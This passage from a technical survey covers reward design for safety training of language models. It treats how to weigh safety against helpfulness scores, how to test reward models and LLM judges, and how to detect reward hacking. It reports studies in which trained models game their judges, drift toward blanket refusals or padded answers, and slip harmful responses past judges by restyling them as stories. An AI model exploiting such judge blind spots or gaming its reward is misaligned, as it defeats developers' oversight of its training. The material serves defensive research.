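The example assumes that both scores run from 0 to 1. In practice, a helpfulness reward model may give scores between −5 and 5 and a judge between 0 and 1. If a developer adds them without rescaling, the helpfulness score will usually determine how the responses rank.

The product is even more sensitive. If helpfulness scores can be negative, a response with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of −2 gets a reward of −2, while an equally unhelpful response with a safety score of 0 gets 0, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward. Reward models trained on rankings also cause trouble because their scores have no fixed zero. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score in the example makes no difference to a sum under GRPO, but it raises the refusal's product to 2.10 and D's to only 1.68, which reverses their order. A developer who multiplies scores therefore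 needs a helpfulness score with a meaningful zero.

Meta's switch used scores from two reward models in the same training run, so Meta also had to consider their scale. It converted the scores, which were between 0 and 1, back to an unbounded scale and then whitened them, shifting and rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. This made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

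Another option is to normalise the scores from each source separately within each group of rollouts, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then add them. *SafeCRS* (2026) does this for a system that recommends films and other items, with separate rewards for relevance, safety and the number of recommendations. Raising the weight on safety from 0.5 to 2 steadily reduced safety violations and changed a measure of relevance by less than 0.3 percent. In this system, at least, normalising made the exact weight much less important.

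Normalising still weights the scores, however, and the weight depends on their spread. In the phishing example, the standard deviation is 0.31 for helpfulness and 0.41 for safety, so adding the normalised scores ranks the responses as h + 0.76s would. The refusal needs a safety weight of 0.8 to beat the phishing kit, so the phishing kit ranks higher, at −0.70 against −0.83. In a group whose safety scores all lie between 0.98 and 1, normalising would make these tiny differences count as much as the difference between a refusal and a full answer.

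*SAW* (2026) recalculates the weights at every training step from the current batch, giving more weight to sources whose scores vary more relative to their mean. Developers can also multiply these weights by their own priorities. Multiplying all of a source's scores by ten leaves its weight unchanged but makes its contribution to the sum ten times as large, so this kind of weighting does not by itself correct a mismatch in scale.

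### Drift towards the easier score

Even with matching scales, a sum can favour whichever score is easier to obtain. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied models given one reward for solving a problem and another for a secondary quality such as brevity. A model can always write a short answer but can only sometimes find the right one. In a simplified model of GRPO with three possible actions, the paper proved that any rule that treats the two rewards alike will end up favouring the easy one, even if the model starts out preferring the hard one.

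In experiments on mathematics and programming, models trained this way often stopped solving the task. One model, asked for the remainder when a large power is divided by 21, learned to reply with only a guess, a few words long. Neither normalising each reward separately nor setting a constraint prevented this collapse. Lowering the weight on the secondary reward only delayed it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

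The team's remedy is a gate that counts the secondary reward only if the response has earned the main one. When the secondary reward was for brevity, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the gate solved 58 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22 percent when trained on the sum of the two rewards. The gated model's answers were still 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness.

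The experiments did not cover safety, but the argument applies to borderline requests. A refusal earns the full safety score every time, while writing a useful answer that stays within the policy takes more skill. A model trained on a simple sum of the scores could therefore drift towards refusing. On harmful requests, the helpfulness score is the easier one to earn, because a model with the relevant knowledge can just comply.

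A safety gate would count helpfulness only for safe responses. It could give 0 to any unsafe response, 1 to a safe refusal and up to 2 to a safe answer, depending on how helpful it is. Unlike the product, this gives credit for safety alone, so a refusal with no helpfulness scores higher than the phishing kit. A safe, helpful answer still scores higher than a refusal.

The developer should probably choose the gate rather than leave it to the team's automatic test. That test trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large shifts. But training on safety alone can quickly lead to blanket refusals, which are a large change. The test might then pick helpfulness as the gate and count safety only for helpful responses, even though safety should be the gate.

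### Weighting the parts of a safety score

The safety score often has several parts of its own. SAVeR² adds its four rewards, with adjustable weights on three of them:

R = R_reasoning + α₁ · R_harmless + α₂ · R_consistent + α₃ · R_useful

Sun and colleagues use these weights to balance the parts of the safety reward against each other, rather than safety against a separate helpfulness score. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but less appealing if some parts are unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, looked for a way to identify such parts without extra labels. They had Llama-3-70B rate responses from about 70,000 preference pairs against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination or protecting privacy. For each rule, they measured how often the higher-rated response was the one people had preferred. They also measured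 the entropy of the ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and low when they concentrate on a few values.

Rules with high entropy predicted people's preferences less well. The correlation was −0.96 on data from PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.84 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, though each figure rests on only ten rules. The team's explanation is that widely scattered ratings resemble random guesses. Its method, ENCORE, therefore gives each rule a weight that shrinks as its entropy H grows:

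w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly entropy affects the weights, and the team set it to 2. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a τ close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy.

A reward model with these weights ranked 88.5 percent of safety pairs correctly on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 85.5 percent for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one set of requests that a model should refuse, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent. On safe requests that look unsafe, accuracy rose only from 70.4 to 72.4 percent. The team did not train a language model with the reward.

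A rule can have low entropy without being reliable. If every response gets the same rating on a rule, the rule has an entropy of zero and gets the largest weight, although it cannot tell responses apart. The team considers this unlikely with a capable judge. A more common case would be a rule about a rare harm. Nearly every response passes it, so its entropy is low whether or not the judge recognises violations. A later version of the paper, *ENCORE* (2026), describes entropy as a smooth proxy for how informative a rule is. The formula also ignores how serious a violation is, so a developer would still have to give extra weight to the rules that matter most.

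SAVeR² also has to protect the model's general reasoning ability, and for this it combines the updates instead of the scores. At each step, it calculates one gradient for safety and another for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that points against the reasoning gradient:

g_safety, corrected = g_safety − [min(0, g_safety · g_reasoning) / |g_reasoning|²] · g_reasoning

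If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the reasoning gradient is (−1, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (0.5, 0.5). To a first approximation, a small step in this direction leaves reasoning unchanged. The correction also slows progress on safety, since it halves the gradient's squared length. Sun and colleagues reduce this effect by choosing reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. The method prioritizes reasoning whenever the two conflict, so a developer who wanted to prioritize safety would have to correct the reasoning gradient instead.

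### Adding a third reward

Commercial developers may also want to reward what users like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added such a signal to its helpfulness and safety rewards. Users of Meta's assistant can mark a response with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions and tried three weights for its predictions, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The table shows each reward's resulting share of the total.

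| Version | Weight for Love | Share for helpfulness | Share for safety | Share for Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 54% | 23% | 23% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety never change, but their shares of the total shrink as the weight for Love grows. Han and colleagues describe this as a limited optimisation budget, where more effort on Love leaves less for the other goals. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both. The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when there was no reason to, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

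Meta scored each response with only one of its three reward models, depending on the type of prompt. The safety model scored responses to adversarial prompts, the helpfulness model scored responses to instruction and reasoning prompts, and the Love model scored responses to prompts from real users. This avoids comparing scores on different scales within a group of rollouts. However, the Love model sometimes gives low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react well to a refusal. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to correct the bias. But when a real user's prompt called for a refusal, only the Love model scored the response.

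For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of mixing the rewards linearly. Li, Woo and colleagues tested the same kind of gate on mathematics and programming. Meta would need a similar condition on the safety score, applied to the prompts from real users, to deal with the bias against refusals.

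## Testing the reward before training

A reward can score any text, so a developer can test it on prepared responses before using it in training. For example, OpenAI could have caught the flaw in its first human-labelled reward model by scoring some refusals of safe requests. All such checks cost far less than a failed training run. Some need only responses that the developer has already ranked, while others need new human labels or thousands of samples from the starting model.

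### Ranking errors on held-out responses

Mu and colleagues generated synthetic ranked responses to fit the weights of their rule-based rewards, and held some back for testing. In this held-out set, they compared every ideal response with each worse response to the same prompt. The error rate is the share of these comparisons in which the worse response scores higher.

Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, so the team subtracted the ideal response's score from the other three scores before plotting them. All the worse responses should then fall below zero. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a request for malicious code.

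| Response | Helpful-only score | Minus ideal | Score with rule-based term | Minus ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal (ideal) | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.7 | −1.8 |
| Refusal that changes the subject | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| Malicious code | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 |

Two of the three worse responses beat the ideal one on the helpful-only score, an error rate of 67 percent. Adding the rule-based term reduces the error rate to zero.

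The real distributions for requests that call for a hard refusal showed a similar change. The helpful-only scores did not separate ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed content, but after the team added the rule-based term, ideal refusals scored highest and disallowed content lowest. The error rate fell for all three types of response. For soft refusals, it was 0.5 percent with the largest grader, or one error in about 200 comparisons, so a test set of this size cannot distinguish a good reward from a slightly better one.

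The error rate leaves out comparisons between two flawed responses. If the malicious code in the example scored 3.0 with the rule-based term, it would outscore both flawed refusals, but the error rate would still be zero. A developer should therefore also count how often an unsafe response outscores a safe one.

The test responses also came from the same process as the ones used for fitting, so the low error rates show only that the reward enforces the rules on similar responses. A trained model may write different kinds of responses, and the grader may score those incorrectly.

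### How far benchmarks predict training results

Public benchmarks apply a similar test to responses collected by other people. In *RewardBench* (2024), each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and the reward model scores each one separately. The safety part includes both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer.

Good reward models now score close to the maximum on this part. *ARES* (2026), which describes a way to find and repair weaknesses in a reward model and the model it trains, reports that a repaired reward model reached 97.6 percent accuracy on safety. On one set of difficult adversarial instructions, the repair raised accuracy from 78.7 to 94.8 percent.

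Training with a reward model that has a high benchmark score does not reliably produce a better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) made the test harder by using new human prompts and asking the reward model to pick the best of four responses, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent. *RewardBench 2* also trained models with PPO using different reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 did about equally well.

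The results were much worse when the reward model and the trained model had different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. With a different base model, even top-scoring reward models often brought no improvement. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but needs to test the decent ones with their own model and prompts to choose among them.

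*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives one reason for the weak link. Ranking accuracy treats every mistake as equally harmful, but some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. A harmless mistake might be misranking two responses that the trained model would never write. Versions of the measure that weight mistakes by their harm usually predicted training results better, though the correlation was still weak in some cases.

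*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists a newer benchmark for document-length responses and another that tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's rubric when the responses are of similar quality. A company with its own safety policy needs a test like the second, because public benchmarks for safety are based on someone else's policy. For example, a benchmark that scores a reward model on preferring refusals over dangerous answers cannot show whether the model recognises the careful partial answers that OpenAI's safe-completions aim for.

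### Which way a judge errs

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that have opposite effects in training. If a judge passes harmful responses, the trained model can learn to write them, and if it flags harmless ones, the model can learn to refuse too much. A comparison with human labels should count the two kinds of error separately.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev before training. Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. They asked it whether a response contains content that meaningfully helps to cause harm. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave either answer a probability of at least 93 percent, and they planned to pass the remaining responses to a stronger judge. They chose 93 percent because, on 100 labelled responses, it was the lowest threshold at which at least 95 percent of the confident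 verdicts were right.

Jev was then tested on 1,609 other responses from WildGuardTest, a set with human labels. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2 percent) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones.

If a developer used one minus the probability of harm as the reward, each of these 30 responses would score above 0.9 out of 1. If the rollouts in training resembled the test set, about 112 of every 1,000 harmful rollouts would earn a reward meant for safe responses. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 75 to 150.

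Jev's misses barely show in its overall figures, and a developer has to look at the harmful responses alone to see them. Jev was confident in its judgments of 81 percent of the responses, and about 98 percent of those judgments were right, mainly because most of the responses were harmless and easy to pass. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

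Raising the threshold to 99 percent reduced the confident misses to 1.9 percent of the harmful responses. But it also increased the share of all responses that Jev was uncertain about from 19 to 63 percent, so the stronger judge would have to grade most of the responses.

The check is cheap once human labels exist. A full pass over the team's 4,324 test items cost 14 US cents in calls to Jev. The check does not show whether a model would learn to exploit the misses, which Lee and colleagues investigated in separate training runs.

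The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a human agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 95 of 100 responses are harmful, and a judge calls 95 of them harmful at random. It will agree with the human labels about 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

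Two judges can agree on 91 percent of responses and still have a kappa of only 0.05, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026) found that high raw agreement between judges could occur with a kappa near zero in automated attacks on language models, where most of the responses under review were failures.

### Blind spots that judges share

A second judge can catch misses by the first, but how well this works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

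Lee and colleagues ran two guard classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, on the same responses. For a fair comparison, they set each classifier's threshold so that it was uncertain about 19.4 percent of the responses, the same share as Jev. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 10.9 percent of the harmful responses and WildGuard 12.4 percent, so each classifier on its own did about as well as Jev.

Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 cases that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama-Guard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 11 percent of the 30, or about 3.

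Suppose a developer rewards a response only if both Jev and Llama-Guard-3 pass it. If the judges' errors were independent, the developer could multiply their miss rates and expect about 12 of every 1,000 harmful responses to get through. With the overlap that Lee and colleagues found, about 56 would get through, nearly five times as many. Adding Llama-Guard-3 still halves the number of misses, but the developer also has to accept its false alarms, of which there were four among its confident verdicts.

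If the second judge sees only the responses the first is unsure about, it cannot correct the first judge's confident misses. This arrangement is common because it saves money.

A more capable judge may not help much either. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 responses from late in two training runs, and the labelers found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

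Ten responses are too few to estimate a rate, and these may have been unusually hard to judge. The two annotators often disagreed, and they never agreed that any of the ten was harmful. The blind spot may therefore be mostly borderline cases that people also disagree about. If so, the policy needs a clearer rule, and a better judge would not be enough.

Stronger judges did help with the responses Jev was uncertain about. In the same sample, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini caught 7 but flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones, which is enough to teach a model to refuse too much.

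A developer choosing a second judge should measure how many of the first judge's errors it catches, since its overall accuracy does not show this. A slightly less accurate judge whose errors differ from the first judge's may be more useful. The developer should also send human reviewers some of the responses that the judges confidently pass, because any set of language models may miss the same errors.

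### Changes in wording and style

A judge should give the same verdict when the same content is written in a different style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99 percent of the time.

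The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each of four safety judges passed as safe.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The largest change was for the HarmBench classifier on stories, where the miss rate rose by 24 percentage points, or 12 more misses among 50 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harm in stories, but it flagged 18 percent of the harmless ones instead of 12 percent.

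Nobody designed these styles to fool a judge. In training, a model that sometimes answers harmful requests with a story would get a higher reward for those answers and could learn the habit without an attacker.

Deliberate changes had larger effects. Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the responses, and some of these additions led WildGuard to pass every harmful response, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the originals. Jev was more robust to the additions tried by Lee and colleagues, who appended opinions, appeals to authority or claims of safety to 801 harmful responses. These reversed at most 1.7 percent of Jev's harmful verdicts and none of the confident ones. Accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to robustness, which a developer has to test separately for each judge.

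The wording of the rubric matters too. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested judges on the same 520 labelled finance responses with three rubrics. Under the first, the judges decided whether the response carried out a harmful behaviour, under the second whether it broke a stated policy, and under the third whether it helped someone commit financial wrongdoing. The correct labels were the same for all three.

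Llama-Guard-3's accuracy ranged from 59.6 to 84.2 percent depending on the rubric, a spread of 24.6 points. For gpt-oss-20B, a general reasoning model, the spread was only 1.4 points.

Lim and colleagues tried to train a judge that varies less. They had GPT-4.1 write a separate rubric for each of about 27,000 labelled examples and discarded rubrics that did not lead another judge to the correct label. They trained the new judge, based on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with only a fixed rubric for two epochs, then raised the share of varied rubrics by 10 percentage points per epoch to 80 percent.

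| Training of the 12-billion-parameter judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma model) | 85.2% | 91.4% | 6.2 points |
| Fixed rubric only | 91.7% | 93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Fixed and varied rubrics mixed from the start | 89.2% | 92.8% | 3.6 points |
| Varied rubrics introduced gradually | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 points |

Mixing in the varied rubrics from the start made the judge less stable than training on one fixed rubric, probably because the generated rubrics contain errors. Introducing them gradually gave the best result. But most of the improvement over the original model came from training on the fixed rubric, and the remaining gain in stability, from 1.4 to 0.8 points, amounts to three or four of the 520 responses.

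### Whether the judge follows the policy

In Lim and colleagues' test, the correct labels never changed, so a judge that ignored the rubrics completely would have a spread of zero. Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts has a similar weakness. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study in which two commercially used judges gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, but still had a severe bias towards responses in a particular position. To test whether a judge follows a policy, a developer has to change the policy so that some of the correct answers change.

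*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including general models such as GPT-5.2 and specialised safety judges, with two variants of an ordinary safety policy. One variant classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one.

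The new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts on a set of prompts in four languages, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average. Their accuracy under the original policy was also about the same whether or not the team included that policy in the prompt. The judges seem to have relied mostly on the idea of safety they had learned in training, which happened to fit the original policy.

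The team then removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", using the same definitions. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still less often than they should have. This suggests that they could apply the definitions, but that the word "unsafe" led them to apply their own standards instead.

Results were similar with an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. Most judges applied it perfectly, but the Claude models and one small model got 15 to 45 percent of the answers wrong on prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport.

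These results weaken one of the main arguments for LLM judges, that a developer can change the reward by editing the rubric. The experiments mostly tested verdicts on users' prompts, although the team found the same pattern with responses. The policy variants were more extreme than most real revisions. A company whose policy resembles those of the large AI developers may see little difference, but a company with unusual rules should check that its judge applies them. If its existing labels record the topic and severity of each item, the company can work out the correct verdicts from the new rules and will need few new labels.

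Judges were better at using new facts than new rules. The team wrote 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, which a judge had to understand to tell whether the prompt was safe. Adding a short explanation of the slang or event raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by 0.06. The judges that adapted best to new policies were not consistently the most accurate, so a developer has to measure both.

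### Responses to attacks

Test sets contain mostly ordinary responses, while safety training uses many adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. The responses came from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges were close to 50 percent accurate, the rate expected from guessing. Changing the threshold did not help. One judge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Keeping only the 41 harmful behaviours that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70 percent.

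The judges did worse on this sample than they would on a typical set of rollouts. To save labelling costs, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. Every harmless response in the sample was therefore one that this other judge had wrongly flagged, and the sample contained few easy refusals. The study shows that judges do badly on hard cases, but it cannot show how often they would be wrong over a whole training run or how much harm the other judge missed.

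The labels measured whether the model complied with the request, so a response with useless instructions could count as harmful. A judge that applies OpenAI's test of meaningful facilitation would disagree with some of these labels and still be right under its own policy.

The study also confirms that judges share blind spots. For some harmful behaviours, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The researchers also tested each judge on the responses that the other three had misjudged. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59 percent to 17–30 percent. Averaging the judges' scores did not bring them clearly closer to the human ratings.

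To test a safety reward, a developer can run the planned training prompts, including the adversarial ones, through the starting model and have people label a sample of the responses. The sample should include some responses that the judge passed, because labelling only flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses.

### Predicting which flaws a model will exploit

These tests can turn up more flaws than a developer has time to fix. A flaw matters in training only if the model produces responses that trigger it.

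Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They multiply how often the starting model writes a flawed kind of response by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying again by the number of responses in each training step gives the flaw's exposure, the number of times per step that training will initially reward it:

exposure = responses per step × production rate × acceptance rate

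The table gives invented figures for three flaws and 256 responses per step.

| Flaw | Judge accepts it | Model produces it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| B | 60% | 3% | 4.6 |
| C | 10% | 8% | 2.0 |

The model is predicted to exploit B first. A developer who looked only at the judge would fix A first, and one who looked only at the model would fix C first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, where a judge compares the model's answer with the correct one. Some judges also accept certain responses that contain no real answer. The researchers measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of such responses, and sampled each starting model 4,000 times to see how often it produced them. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in 36 main runs, using the judge's verdict as the only reward.

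In 12 of these runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw, and the first one it exploited was always the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in 6 of the runs, and the one the model produced most often in 2. The model did not learn to exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps.

The team also recorded predictions before ten further runs. For six of them, it chose two flaws so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one first, while either the acceptance rate or the production rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six, and exposure also predicted roughly when the exploitation would start. In the other four runs, the team blocked one flaw with a fixed rule to simulate a repair, and exposure correctly predicted the next flaw in three. In the two runs where the team fixed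 the flaw that the judge accepted most often, the fix did not change which flaw the model exploited first.

The prediction covers only the first flaw. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced it, even though its exposure had been low at the start. Once most responses in a group use the first flaw, their average reward is high, and GRPO favours anything the judge accepts even more often. A developer who repairs only the flaw with the highest exposure may therefore just delay the problem.

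Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When a model rarely solves a problem legitimately, a flawed response that the judge accepts scores higher than most of its group. Such responses had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The study's main weakness is that the original model produced the flaws in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the team added them to the fine-tuning data to make them more frequent. In the three control runs without these additions, the model exploited nothing. The study also tested only one small model and flaws the team already knew about, and a larger model might find others.

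Nobody has shown that the method works for safety rewards, but a developer could estimate exposure in the same way. The flaws would be kinds of harmful response that the judge passes, such as harmful advice written as a story. The developer would sample the starting model's responses to the training prompts and count how often each kind appears. If a kind never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075 percent, so exposure is probably below 0.2 with 256 responses per step.

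The calculation should use the full reward, because correct refusals also pass the safety judge. If most responses to a harmful request are refusals, a harmful response that passes the judge has almost no advantage over them from the safety score. If the reward also includes a helpfulness score, the harmful response can get the highest total in its group, because it usually looks more helpful than a refusal.

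## Detecting reward hacking during training

Offline tests evaluate a reward source on a fixed set of responses, but training keeps changing the responses it scores. If the reward source overrates some kind of response, each update makes that kind more likely. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand before training can affect most of them a few hundred steps later. Developers can't detect this from the reward alone, because it rises whether the model is improving or exploiting errors, so they need other measurements during the run.

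### Overoptimized reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked both models' scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

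In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 and falls back to zero when it reaches about 148.

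Gold scores improved with larger reward models and with more comparisons, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from training, though its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. Adding a penalty for this divergence worked like stopping the run early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

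Random errors in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1.6. Training partly rewards errors that happen to raise the score, but average quality still rises with the score. Since the gold score fell, the errors must have had some other pattern. For example, they might grow as responses become less like those the reward model was trained on.

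The experiment used small models, and its gold standard was itself a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same pattern appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### The same fall with a judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found reward hacking with judges that score responses against a rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much to run, scored the model's answers to separate test questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31 percent. By step 600, GPT-4o mini's score had climbed to 72 percent, while Sonnet's had fallen below its peak. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points.

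Even if the stronger judge was stricter, a constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall while the other rises. Judging errors that change as the responses change could still produce this pattern, so the team also looked at the responses, which had become more uniform and template-like.

Reward models and judges tend to fail in different ways. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so it is least reliable on unfamiliar ones, as Meta found with Llama 2. It can also learn to reward features that happened to accompany good responses, such as length or style. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes these two as known weaknesses of reward models and of judges that give a single overall score.

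A judge with a rubric checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the model being trained can learn to score well without satisfying the user. It might praise its own answer, use phrases that the judge scores highly, or pad the answer until it contains something to match each criterion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from the training judge's errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had started counting as met since the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate judge, it stayed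 between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

The two judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the errors, the response met only some parts of a criterion. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the exact one. A safety criterion such as "acknowledges the user's distress and encourages professional help" would be prone to the first kind of error, and splitting it in two, as OpenAI did with its propositions, should help.

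However, a better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the more accurate judge in a model's medical training, then had the frontier models compare the model's answers from before and after. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain and only 9 percent on errors or content to avoid, so adding material nearly always raised the score.

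### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows which biases a judge has or when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second only checks for a planted feature:

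reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The trained model receives only the total, but the researchers can track the clean score separately.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. They planted one feature per run, for a total of eight runs. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a specific output format. The researchers counted hacking as having started once two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

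The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. It never learned to use blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks or the special format in health answers. The team suspects that these features are so rare in those settings that the model would have needed much longer to discover them.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
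| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers. If 10 percent of good answers and 17 percent of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54. Within each task, the model exploited features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to appear in them. The pattern is based on three runs per task and is weaker across tasks. Particular words had the highest ratio of all, but the model exploited two features with lower ratios sooner.

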